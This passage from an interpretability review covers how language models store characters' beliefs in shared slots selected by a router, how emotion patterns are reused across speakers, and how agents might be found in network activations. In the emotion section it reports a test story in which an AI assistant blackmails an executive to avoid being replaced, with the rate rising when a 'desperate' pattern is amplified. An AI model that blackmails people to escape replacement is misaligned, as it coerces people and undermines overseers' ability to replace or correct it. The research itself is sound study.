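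Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how a model keeps a character's belief separate from the truth. When the model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," one small part of its activations, which they call a slot, holds a colour. They trained an edit to this slot to control answers about Anna's belief. The same edit controlled answers about the real cup 87% to 95% as well as an edit can control the answers it was trained on, so beliefs and facts share the slot. When the model reads the question, another part, the router, selects the belief or the fact.

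Copying the router from a story about a different object in a different colour made each model switch its answer from the cup's real colour to the believed one, or back, in all 90 test items. The copying never brought over the other story's colour. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router lowered accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

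In one model, a probe at the word for the colour distinguished believed colours from actual ones with perfect accuracy, while a control with shuffled labels was near chance. Yet the slot at that word doesn't determine which of the two the model reports, so someone who relied on the probe would have looked for Anna's belief in the wrong place. Steele and colleagues used short sentences of a few fixed types and models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, so their result may not apply to a long novel. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports from earlier work that representations of a character's beliefs change with details of wording that should be irrelevant, whereas representations of the facts are fairly stable.

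Emotions show the same kind of sharing. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patterns represent whichever emotion matters for the next words and aren't a lasting record of each character's emotions. The model has one set for whoever is speaking and a nearly unrelated set for the other speaker, and it reuses both sets for any pair of people. The patterns also affect what the model writes. In a test story where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and weakening it reduced the rate to zero.

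A detector may therefore find no part of the network that represents only Anna. The model stores her belief as a colour in a shared slot, which it looks up when somebody asks, and represents her feelings with patterns it also uses for Ben. Editing these shared parts to give Anna a new policy would probably change Ben's as well. The text about Anna describes only her, so it may be easier to change her policy by describing a different one in the prompt, but we would then have to rely on the network to infer the consequences correctly.

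### Searching without a name

All these researchers knew which agents to look for. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm doesn't require that knowledge, and it can work with observations of only part of the underlying dynamics, so one could try it on a network's activations. It would return objects and their boundaries, but no goals.

*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) shows that such a search can't rely on observation alone. It constructs two cellular automata that produce exactly the same history from the same starting grid, with copies of one pattern in two places. In the first automaton, changing one copy never affects the other, while in the second it does. Because the histories are identical, no measure of the history can tell the two automata apart. Recording which changes affect which regions isn't enough either, because that record can be the same for a pattern that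 passes on its content and for a channel that destroys it. We have to make changes and also measure how much information arrives.

Nobody appears to have applied the Bayesian comparison, rarity or the bridge transform to the agents that a large trained network represents. Xu and Rivera's classifier came closest to a formal measure on a large model, but it examined the model itself, LLaMA-2-7B, and not the people described in the mathematics problems it was given. The classifier could partly distinguish training that corrected the model on every word of a problem from training that corrected it on a single random word, even with a new set of problems.

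A first test on a small network looks feasible. We could replace one of Ehrlich and colleagues' automata with a thermostat's controller and the other with a room. The training data would need some random heater settings so that the network could learn what cooling does at 2 degrees. If the network then kept separate distributions for the controller and the room, we could write a random policy's heater settings into the sequence and read off the predicted temperatures. The room's distribution treats a setting only as an input, so it shouldn't matter that the controller would never have chosen it. This would provide the swap that the 2022 plan lacked and let us estimate the controller's rarity. However, it works only because somebody has already marked the interface by giving the heater settings separate symbols in the data.
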